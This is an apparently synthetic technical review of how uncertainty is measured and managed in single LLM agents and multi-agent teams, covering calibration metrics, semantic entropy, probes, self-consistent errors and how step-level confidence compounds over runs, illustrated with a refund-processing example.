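# Measuring and managing uncertainty in teams of language-model agents, from design to deployment

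## What uncertainty means in a team of language-model agents

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop. It plans, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop with an agent that books flights. At each turn the agent takes an action, which may be a question to the customer, a function call or a line of private planning. It then receives an observation, and both the action and the observation go into a state on which the next action depends. The state consists of the conversation log, which the agent can read in full, and the airline's database, which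 it sees only through the answers to its queries. A run is one complete execution of a task, including every step, tool result and message.

A multi-agent system puts several LLM agents on one task and lets them exchange messages. In a chain, each agent works on the previous one's output. In other systems, an agent called the orchestrator splits up the task, assigns the pieces to subagents and assembles their results. In a debate, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Teams can now be very large. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers at the AI company Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Research on uncertainty has mostly dealt with much smaller teams and small or older models.

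### Agent level and system level

A company might handle refunds with a chain of three agents. A searcher looks up the price, an analyst calculates the refund, and a reviewer approves the payment, which the company cannot reverse once it is sent. Suppose a customer cancels a yearly subscription with five months left and asks for her money back for the unused months. The searcher finds a page that lists the subscription at €480, but the customer had a discount and paid €360. The analyst takes five twelfths of €480 and gives the reviewer a figure of €200. The reviewer checks this amount against the refund policy and finds nothing wrong, so the company pays €200 when it owed €150.

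Each agent's work looks sound by itself. The searcher copied the price exactly from the page, the analyst's arithmetic is right, and the reviewer applied the correct policy. Agent-level uncertainty is uncertainty about one agent's output, and a score based only on the analyst's sum or the reviewer's check will show very little of it here. System-level uncertainty is uncertainty about the whole team's result, which in this case depended on a price that only the searcher looked up.

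For example, suppose the searcher finds the right price 90 times in 100, and the analyst does the arithmetic correctly 99 times in 100, whether or not the price is right. The payment is then right about 89 times in 100 (0.90 × 0.99). Adding a reviewer that catches every arithmetic error raises this only to 90 times in 100.

In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction on a graph. Each node represents one agent in one round, and arrows connect each response to the later ones that drew on it. Each node has its own uncertainty, and the system has a single uncertainty that covers all the nodes. They tested debate and a more adaptive arrangement with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, both older models. Teams could be more accurate than a single model even as standard uncertainty scores, computed only on the team's final answer, became worse at predicting whether that answer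 was right.

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the uncertainties of individual agents can accumulate and cascade through a network, because one agent may treat another's fabrication as valid input, and the fabrication may gain credibility as agents repeat it. They say designers must quantify and manage uncertainty at both the agent level and the system level to keep control throughout the system's lifecycle, with a moderator to oversee the team. The paper has no experiments, so it cannot show that any measure meets this requirement. There was little to test at the time. As late as 2026, Oh and colleagues knew of no method in the field designed for multi-agent systems; *UMAS* appeared in October of that year.

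### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers have long distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself and cannot be reduced. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or computation could in principle reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. If she is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is roughly aleatoric. If her best estimate is 20% but she has too little data to be confident in it, her uncertainty about the estimate is epistemic.

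There is an exact version for a learner that has not settled on one model. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, x for the question and y for the answer. Then

H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and E averages over the settings of θ that the learner still finds plausible. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average spread within each candidate model, which counts as aleatoric. The last term is the mutual information between answer and parameters. It measures how far the candidates disagree, and it counts as epistemic.

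Suppose we ask whether the refund policy covers a set-up fee. A single model that gives yes a 50% chance has one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. Two equally plausible models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no, also have one bit of uncertainty in total, but all of it is epistemic.

The formula is hard to apply to an LLM. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deployed LLM has only one set of parameters. The last term measures disagreement between candidate models, so with a single candidate it is zero, and the model's ignorance is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers work around this with proxies, for instance by training several light variants of one model and comparing them.

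Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper unrelated to that of Hu and colleagues despite the shared heading, that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself needs reassessment for LLM agents, partly because the definitions contradict one another. For the two models that disagree about the set-up fee, the formula above gives the maximum epistemic uncertainty. Another definition, based on how many models remain plausible, gives a value close to the minimum because only two are left. Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric. A model too simple for its data makes errors that more data will not remove. Some researchers call these errors irreducible, while others reply that one could always choose a better model. The estimates also don't separate well in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others, across a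 wide range of methods, in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to ask questions can change whether its uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Say the customer has two subscriptions and has not said which one she cancelled. The conversation so far doesn't settle the matter, so on that basis the uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric. But the agent can ask her, which makes the same uncertainty reducible, or epistemic. When the agent stops asking, it becomes aleatoric again until somebody thinks of another question. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label depends on which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce, a point Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made about engineering models in 2009. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather have researchers study underspecification, which occurs when the user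 has left out information or has not made the task itself clear. By a count they cite, 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, contain such ambiguities.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is too limited, a criticism that applies whether or not agents are involved. Researchers want to discuss a model's predictive uncertainty, how more data might change it, performance, and dispersion in the data, but the two-way view "fundamentally only has capacity for two concepts". *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) discusses this passage and describes their remedy, which starts from a decision and its associated loss. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available choice, and its epistemic part is how much further data is expected to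 reduce that loss.

Lin and colleagues argue that the distinction still matters because the two types of uncertainty call for different actions. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user, while a missing fact is a reason to look something up or hand the decision over. A system cannot tell from one overall number which of these to do. Kirchhof and colleagues also concede that the terms convey a rough intention and remain useful in training models, provided that authors define them exactly.

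Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a system on this reply. It proposes several interpretations of what the user wants and estimates how likely each possible next action is under each interpretation. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the system asks the user. If they do not, but the right action is still unclear within each interpretation, it uses its tools to check the world. The system uses the formula above with interpretations in place of θ, but the labels are swapped, so disagreement, which was the epistemic term, is now the aleatoric one. Li, Zhang and colleagues say that they use the two words as operational labels for where the missing information lies.

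In their count of 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, 89.1% of the cases of missing information concerned the world and 10.9% the user. An agent that always asks the customer will therefore mostly ask the wrong party. The system, running on the small model Qwen3-8B, completed 28.17% of tasks on average, which beat the strongest earlier method but is still too low to call it reliable.

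Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, starts from the critique and drops the old terms. At each step, his agents report one number for their confidence in the chosen action and another for their uncertainty about whether the request is complete. They ask for clarification when that uncertainty passes a threshold. He tested this on five models, including GPT-5.1, in a simulated household where half the tasks lacked necessary details. The F1 score was 73% higher on average than with a single confidence number. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked.

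The split is therefore still useful only for identifying the action that would reduce the doubt. The team has to ask the customer which subscription she means, but it can look up what she paid in the payment records. The right action depends on the available tools, as Kirchhof and colleagues would expect, since a searcher without access to those records has to ask the customer about the price as well. Sometimes no such action exists. Oh and colleagues note that several next steps may be equally valid. A model that spreads its probability over all of them looks uncertain, though it may lack no information.

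### What agents add

Lin and colleagues list three further sources of uncertainty that the classical split does not capture well. One is tools and environments, which return noisy, partial or outdated observations. The €480 in the refund case came from a real page, and inspecting the searcher's model would not have revealed that it was the wrong figure, but querying a different source might have.

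The probability that an agent's own LLM assigns to an incoming message is a poor measure of the sender's uncertainty or reliability. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which another LLM plays the customer. They compared the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the customer's messages with those from the model that wrote them, and the two distributions differed markedly.

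Uncertainty also arises as errors accumulate over steps. Each step builds on earlier output, so the errors are not independent. The wrong price went into the analyst's sum and from there into the approval. Replanning or going back to an earlier step can help, but how much depends heavily on timing. Rechecking the price takes only one query, but if it happens after the payment, the company is already €50 short.

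The remaining source of uncertainty is communication. A hand-off is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input, and information about uncertainty can be lost there. If the searcher writes "Price: €480" and leaves out that this was the general price list, the analyst has no sign that the figure is uncertain. The reviewer's approval may not help much either. Agents that share a training history can share flaws, so their agreement may be false consensus, which comes from copying or common errors and adds no independent evidence. Besides asking the user or checking the world, the analyst can ask the searcher where the number came from.

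### Judging a score

A system needs numbers to act on uncertainty. Confidence should be higher when an output is more likely to be right, and an uncertainty score should be lower. Confidence is calibrated if outputs with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. For example, if confidence is calibrated, eight in ten refunds with confidence 0.8 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. To compute it, we sort the outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the outputs. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an output and y is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both.

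AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct output gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The accuracy-rejection curve uses the same ranking to reject the least confident outputs first, and plots the accuracy of the remaining outputs against the share rejected. Lin and colleagues describe the similar risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share answered.

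Ten refunds, of which eight are right and two are wrong, could be scored in three ways. Score A gives every refund 0.8. Score B gives 1.0 to six of the right refunds and 0.5 to the other two right ones and both wrong ones. Score C gives 0.99 to all the right refunds and 0.98 to both wrong ones.

| Score | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy after rejecting the four least confident |
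|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.16 | 50% | 80% on average |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 87.5% | 100% |
| C | 0.19 | 0.19 | 100% | 100% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer decide which refunds to hold back first, so its accuracy-rejection curve is flat. Score B is just as well calibrated and also identifies the four refunds that deserve a second look. The Brier score reflects this difference because it combines calibration with resolution, the ability to separate easy cases from hard ones. Score A's Brier score of 0.16 comes entirely from the 80% success rate (0.8 × 0.2), and Score B's is 0.06 lower because of its resolution.

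Score C has the opposite fault. It ranks perfectly, but anyone who reads 0.98 as a probability will approve both wrong payments. Its ECE also depends on where the bins are divided, and a boundary between 0.98 and 0.99 would raise it from 0.19 to 0.20. That change is small, but Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method ranks best. Most of these measures have further problems on long runs.

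All of them also depend on what counts as "right". Suppose the analyst's sums are correct 99 times in 100, and it reports a confidence of 0.99 each time. It is perfectly calibrated if scored on its sums, but overconfident by about ten points if scored on the payments, which are right about 89 times in 100 before any review.

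## Measuring uncertainty in one agent's answer

Most measures of a language model's uncertainty come from question answering, where the output is a short text that a grader can mark right or wrong. The measures need different kinds of access to the model. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, which not every provider reveals. Others need only text, so they work with any model, but they may take ten or more answers to the same question. Probes use internal activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute as it processes text, so they work only with models whose activations the user can read.

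| Measure | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability, perplexity | Token probabilities | None |
| Predictive entropy | Token probabilities | About ten more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text (token probabilities optional) | About ten more answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Agreement among answers | Text | Two to ten more answers |
| Stated confidence | Text | One more line, or one more call |
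| Probability of "true" | Token probabilities | Several more answers, plus one call |
| Probe | Internal activations, and marked answers for training | Almost none after training |

### Token probabilities

For an answer s made up of tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, the sequence log-probability is

log P(s | x) = log P(s₁ | x) + log P(s₂ | s₁, x) + …

where x is the prompt. Long answers score worse even when no single token was in doubt. Five tokens with probability 0.9 each give a log-probability of −0.53, or a probability of 0.59 for the whole answer, while twenty such tokens give −2.11, or 0.12. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and it comes to 1.11 in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this kind of correction has had some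 empirical success but has little theoretical justification. An average can also bury the one token that matters. If the analyst in the refund chain writes a long sentence and its model spreads probability over several values only at the amount, the perplexity of the sentence will still be low.

Computing both numbers takes almost no work beyond generating the answer. But they measure how likely one particular string was, and a model may put a little probability on each of many strings that all mean €150.

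Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution over answers:

PE(x) = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x)

Computing the entropy exactly would require summing over every possible text y, so in practice people estimate it from a sample of answers. Entropy also depends on wording. If a model answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", the entropy rises even though all three mean the same thing.

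### Semantic entropy and agreement

Farquhar and colleagues therefore measure the spread over meanings. Their method samples several answers to one question and uses a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy over the groups. A discrete version uses the share of samples in each group instead, so it needs no token probabilities.

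Suppose the analyst has the right price and works out the refund ten times. Seven answers come to €150, two to €200 and one to €160, each in different words. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Counting the ten strings as ten different answers would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten answers mean €150, the semantic entropy is 0 however they are worded.

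In 2024 tests, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 79.0% over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 69.1% for the entropy of the raw strings. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are long out of date.

The grouping is a weak point. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The method put these into separate groups and flagged a correct answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) splits measures of this kind into an operator, which decides how two answers relate, and an aggregator, which combines the comparisons into one score. The error here came from the operator, so changing the entropy formula would not have fixed it.

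Uncertainty is harder to measure in longer texts because two texts may agree on some points and differ on others. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues broke each text into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The computation required grows with the number of claims.

A simpler measure is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, which researchers call self-consistency. For the analyst's ten answers, it is 0.7. It doesn't depend on how the other answers are divided, so splits of 7–3 and 7–1–1–1 both score 0.7, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94.

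### Stated confidence

An agent can also state how confident it is, which takes one line and works with any model. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between samples on 17 tasks, using three mid-sized open models that reason at length before answering. When they took several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the majority answer. They also tried a combined score, the plain average of agreement and stated confidence. The AUROCs, in per cent, were as follows.

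| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Stated confidence, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Combined, 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 73.8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.2 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 74.9 |

The combined score worked better with two answers than either measure alone did with eight. This is the study's most useful result for agents that generate a long chain of reasoning for every sample. However, these figures are averages, and the results varied widely. On law questions, stated confidence from one answer reached only 57.4%, not far above guessing.

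AUROC tests only how confidence scores rank answers, and the scores themselves can be far off. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-choice questions and found Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. The paper also concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence is thin, because the two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

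Some later models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one of two test conditions and mildly overconfident in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, so withholding answers below a confidence threshold would stop very few of its mistakes.

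The gap between stated confidence and actual success was much wider on open research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each before attempting any. On the 87 that were valid and still open, the average probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine (10.3%). The probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 71.4%. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with the high-probability problems, even though the probabilities themselves were far too high. The evidence for the ranking is limited, because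 there were only nine successes and some were on linked problems.

The refund chain's reviewer, by contrast, judges another agent's work. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that when commercial models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, the newer generation's verdicts are more consistent with its stated confidence than those of earlier models, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

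### The model's probability that its answer is true

To compute P(True), one shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability the model gives to the token for "true". In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt also contained the other answers the model had sampled and up to 20 solved examples. This version therefore takes about as much computation as semantic entropy, and it also needs token probabilities. Its average AUROC was 69.8%, about nine points below semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve with model size.

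### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. To train one, researchers collect answers, label each one right or wrong, and fit the classifier to the model's activations, often those at the last token. Running the trained probe takes almost no compute.

The weakness of a probe is that it depends on its training data. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on the final layer and found that it worked worse when the new questions came from a different dataset. Overall, it averaged 68.7%. A company that trained a probe on last year's refund questions could not assume that it would work on questions about a new product, and would need newly marked answers to test it.

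### The same wrong answer every time

Now suppose the analyst miscounts the remaining months the same way in all ten samples and answers €120 each time. The semantic entropy is 0 and the agreement is 1, just as if all ten answers were right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects errors that change with the random seed, but not errors that a model has learned or that follow from a systematic fault in its reasoning.

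Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this weakness affects each uncertainty measure. They sampled 15 answers per question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 gave the same wrong answer, even if the wording differed. They tested each measure separately on these errors and on all other errors, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions.

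| Measure | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| P(True) | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 86–96% | 75–86% |

The result for semantic entropy is true almost by definition, because the test selected errors whose samples all agree. The other rows are more informative because they show that these errors also look much like correct answers in the model's token probabilities, in its judgement of its own answer and, to a lesser degree, in its activations.

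Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. They did not test current models, but if the pattern holds for those, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5-14B. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the new probe's score with the original probe's. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test, to between 81% and 93% for probes trained on the same dataset.

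### Varying the question

Another remedy is to ask the same model the same question in different words. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) puts each test question to a model in at least five equivalent wordings. It classes the model's ability on that question as reliable if every wording gets a right answer, brittle if only some do, and absent if none does. Sampling ten answers to a single wording cannot reveal a brittle ability if that wording always leads to the same answer.

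Current models still have this problem on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants, and the weakest of the 18 models dropped far more.

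Independent errors alone could produce that drop, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only about 89% of the time. The best models also got at least one right answer in every family, so asking again can expose most of their failures here. However, Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the rates are little guide to how often models fail on ordinary questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

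*Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiverseAgentEntropy, an uncertainty score based on varying the question. It uses several copies of one model as agents and measures the uncertainty in that model's answer to one question. The model first writes variants of the question that depend on the same fact. For "What is the city flower of Shanghai?", one variant asks what role the flower plays in the city's conservation efforts. In the standard set-up, one of five agents gets the original question, another gets a paraphrase, and the other three get questions that approach the fact from different perspectives.

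After answering its own question, each agent talks to one agent at a time, choosing one that disagrees with it about the original question. It reads that agent's question and latest reply, then keeps or revises its answer. The exchange ends when all agents agree, when every agent has kept its answer for two rounds in a row, or when the round limit is reached. An agent that changed its answer in r of the R rounds gets a weight proportional to R − r + 1. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the weighted final answers.

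Suppose that after three rounds four agents answer "white magnolia" and one answers "white peony". Three of the magnolia agents never changed their answer and the fourth changed once, so their weights are 4, 4, 4 and 3. The peony agent changed twice, so its weight is 2. Magnolia then has 15/17 of the weight, and the entropy is 0.36 nats, compared with 0.50 if all five agents had equal weight. In the stricter of two versions, the system declines to answer when the entropy exceeds that of a 3–2 split, about 0.67, or when the leading answer is "I don't know".

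Feng and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. Across all questions, its AUROC was 83.3% for Claude and 71.3% for Llama, compared with 79.2% and 69.4% for semantic entropy. But 57% of the questions came from a single dataset, in which every question rests on a false assumption. On that dataset, the method did no better than semantic entropy for Llama, and P(True) beat both. The gains were larger on FreshQA, a set of general factual questions, where the method's AUROC for Claude was 83.6%, compared with 71.9% for the best alternative method.

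The effect on the answers was modest. When Llama declined 8.4% of the questions, 84.1% of its remaining answers were right. Checking agreement across paraphrases, with no interaction, gave 81.8% accuracy at the same rate of declining. The full method averages 25 model calls per question, compared with seven for the paraphrase check and five or six for most of the sampling methods.

Feng and colleagues also prove that the weighted answers converge on the model's stored belief as the numbers of agents and rounds grow. They assume that the model has the fact and that all but a few rounds of interaction bring the answers closer to it, and they call these assumptions relatively strict. The outcome is less predictable when the model lacks the fact. In a trial with 50 such questions, the agents kept disagreeing in 36% of cases and settled on "I don't know" in 54%. In the other 10% they agreed on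 a wrong answer, so the blind spot returns despite the extra computation.

### When the output is an action

An agent's output is often a tool call, and the measures rank differently on tool calls. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models of up to 12 billion parameters a request and a list of functions, and scored the models' calls before running them. On all the solvable tasks combined, the sequence log-probability of one output had an AUROC of 76%. Semantic entropy from ten samples reached 72%, and P(True) and predictive entropy each reached 68%. The standard error for a single model is typically 2.5 to 3 points, so the log-probability's lead over semantic entropy is modest, but these results give no reason to draw ten samples instead of one.

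Output length may be part of the explanation. The average log-probability per token, which does correct for length, reached only 71%, while the number of tokens alone reached 61%. Requests that need several calls produce longer outputs with more places to go wrong, so correcting for length may discard useful information on a mixture of tasks.

Grouping by meaning is also harder for function calls than for sentences. The entailment tools that work on sentences gave poor results on calls, so Ye and colleagues first grouped calls only if their text was identical. This overstates the uncertainty when two calls differ only in spacing or argument order. Grouping calls by their parsed structure instead consistently improved the sampling measures.

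Parsing cannot always show whether two actions are equivalent because, as Lin and colleagues point out, two different database queries can return the same result. One query might look up the customer and then her latest payment, while another searches the latest payments for her name, and both find €360. A system could run both queries and compare the results, but this only works for actions that change nothing, which excludes sending refunds.

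Identical calls can also give different results at different times. If the analyst proposes the same balance query ten times, the semantic entropy of those queries is 0, but the balance will differ before and after the refund. Probes may not solve this problem either, since Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions also work for tool use.

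## From single steps to a whole run

Suppose a single agent now handles the whole refund, from looking up the price to working out the amount and sending the payment. The measures described so far score each step separately, but the company wants to know how likely the run is to end with the right payment. Combining the step scores into one number is hard because the steps depend on one another.

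### Uncertainty per turn and per run

Oh and colleagues put the agent's loop of actions, states and observations into a formula that covers both levels. Let E₀ be the task specification and O₀ the customer's first message, and let Aᵢ, Eᵢ and Oᵢ be the action, the updated state and the resulting observation in turn i. If U is an entropy, the uncertainty of the run is

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

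where the sum goes over all turns. The bracket is the turn-level uncertainty. It covers what the agent might do next and what might come back from the customer or a tool. The whole expression is the run-level uncertainty.

Most earlier methods keep only part of this expression. Measures for a single question keep U(A₁ | O₀), the uncertainty of the answer given the question. Methods for multi-step reasoning usually omit the first term and have no observations to include. They combine the uncertainties of the steps by taking the sum, the maximum or a weighted average. For three steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the sum is 0.9, the maximum 0.7 and the plain average 0.3. As with tokens, a sum grows with length and an average can hide the one step that went wrong.

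Whichever version a system uses, Oh and colleagues require that successful runs have lower uncertainty on average than failed ones. Entropy doesn't guarantee this, because it also rises when an agent has several equally good things to say or do.

The table shows results for three simple scores tested on τ²-bench with two models that are now old. Each score is averaged over the agent's own actions, and the last three columns give the AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones.

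| Model and domain | Success rate | Negative log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 59.7% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 62.4% | 61.1% | 68.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 46.9% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 58.0% |

Most of these results are close to chance, and the last row rests on very few failures. Oh and colleagues also traced average uncertainty over the course of the runs. The curves for successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart. In the telecom domain, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end in failed runs than in successful ones.

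Their explanation is that a fixed average doesn't account for what the actions do. If the refund agent is unsure of the price and checks the payment records, the check removes the doubt, but the average still includes it. An agent that never had the doubt and never checked gets a better score. They argue that an estimator should let uncertainty accumulate but also let it fall after an action that gathers information. Testing such an estimator turn by turn is difficult because only four of the 44 agent benchmarks they surveyed label individual turns.

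### Why step confidences do not multiply

Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success can give the wrong probability for the whole run, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a small example in which one fair coin decides two steps, and the run succeeds only if both steps do. In one version, both steps succeed on heads. Each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is calibrated, and the product is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. In another version, one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The confidences and their product are the same, but the run never succeeds.

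For two steps, the effect has an exact formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the steps' success rates and ρ the correlation between their outcomes. Then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the run succeeds with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, while the product gives 0.81. Whatever the correlation, the true value must lie between 0.80 and 0.90, so the product is off by at most 0.09. With more steps, the range widens and correlations between pairs of steps no longer determine the run's success probability.

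Multiplication does work with conditional probabilities. Let λₜ be the chance that step t fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. The probability R that the whole run succeeds is then

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T)

however the steps depend on each other. In the example with p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the second step succeeds 95% of the time after a success, and 0.9 × 0.95 is again 0.855. The formula also shows how quickly small risks add up. A 5% risk of failure at every step leaves about a 60% chance of success after ten steps, 36% after twenty and 8% after fifty. To succeed 90% of the time over ten steps, the agent would have to bring the risk per step down to about 1%.

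The conditional rates are hard to measure late in a run, because only runs without an earlier failure can be used. If each step has a 5% risk of failure, about 81 of 1,000 recorded runs would reach the fiftieth step without one. Lin and colleagues suggest fitting an estimator directly to the outcomes of whole runs when there are enough labelled examples.

### Retries and what counts as a failed step

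All this assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but agents can often recover by repeating a failed query or changing their plan. Suppose that each of ten steps fails 5% of the time, and that the agent notices every failure and tries once more, with the same 5% risk. Each step then remains wrong 0.25% of the time, and the run succeeds about 97.5% of the time instead of 60%. If the agent notices only half of its failures, the run succeeds about 77% of the time. If a retry repeats the original mistake, as with the consistent errors of the previous section, it doesn't improve the success rate.

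The assumption also depends on what counts as success for a step. If "look up the price" only means copying a figure correctly from a page, all three steps of the refund run succeed and the payment is still wrong. Alternatively, a step could count as successful if the run can still end well after it. The wrong lookup then counts as a success, since the agent could still check the payment records, and the run fails only at the irreversible payment. Lin and colleagues point out that with this definition the run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, so even the example with opposite sides of the coin no longer arises. However, nobody can see during the run whether a good ending is still possible, and judging that is the same problem as estimating the run's reliability.

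### Overconfidence and dependence

In practice, a system estimates a run's chance of success by multiplying the confidences the agent reports for each step, which may differ from the true success rates. Overconfidence makes this estimate too high, while positive dependence, where a success makes later successes more likely, makes it too low.

If a run has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time overall and 95% of the time after a success, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95⁹, or about 57%. Multiplying the overall rates gives only 35%. Multiplying an agent's reported confidence gives 74% if it reports 0.97 at each step and 60% if it reports 0.95. The 60% is nearly right because overstating each step's overall success rate almost offsets the error of treating the steps as independent. A product that matches the success rate on one set of tasks may therefore be badly wrong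 on longer ones.

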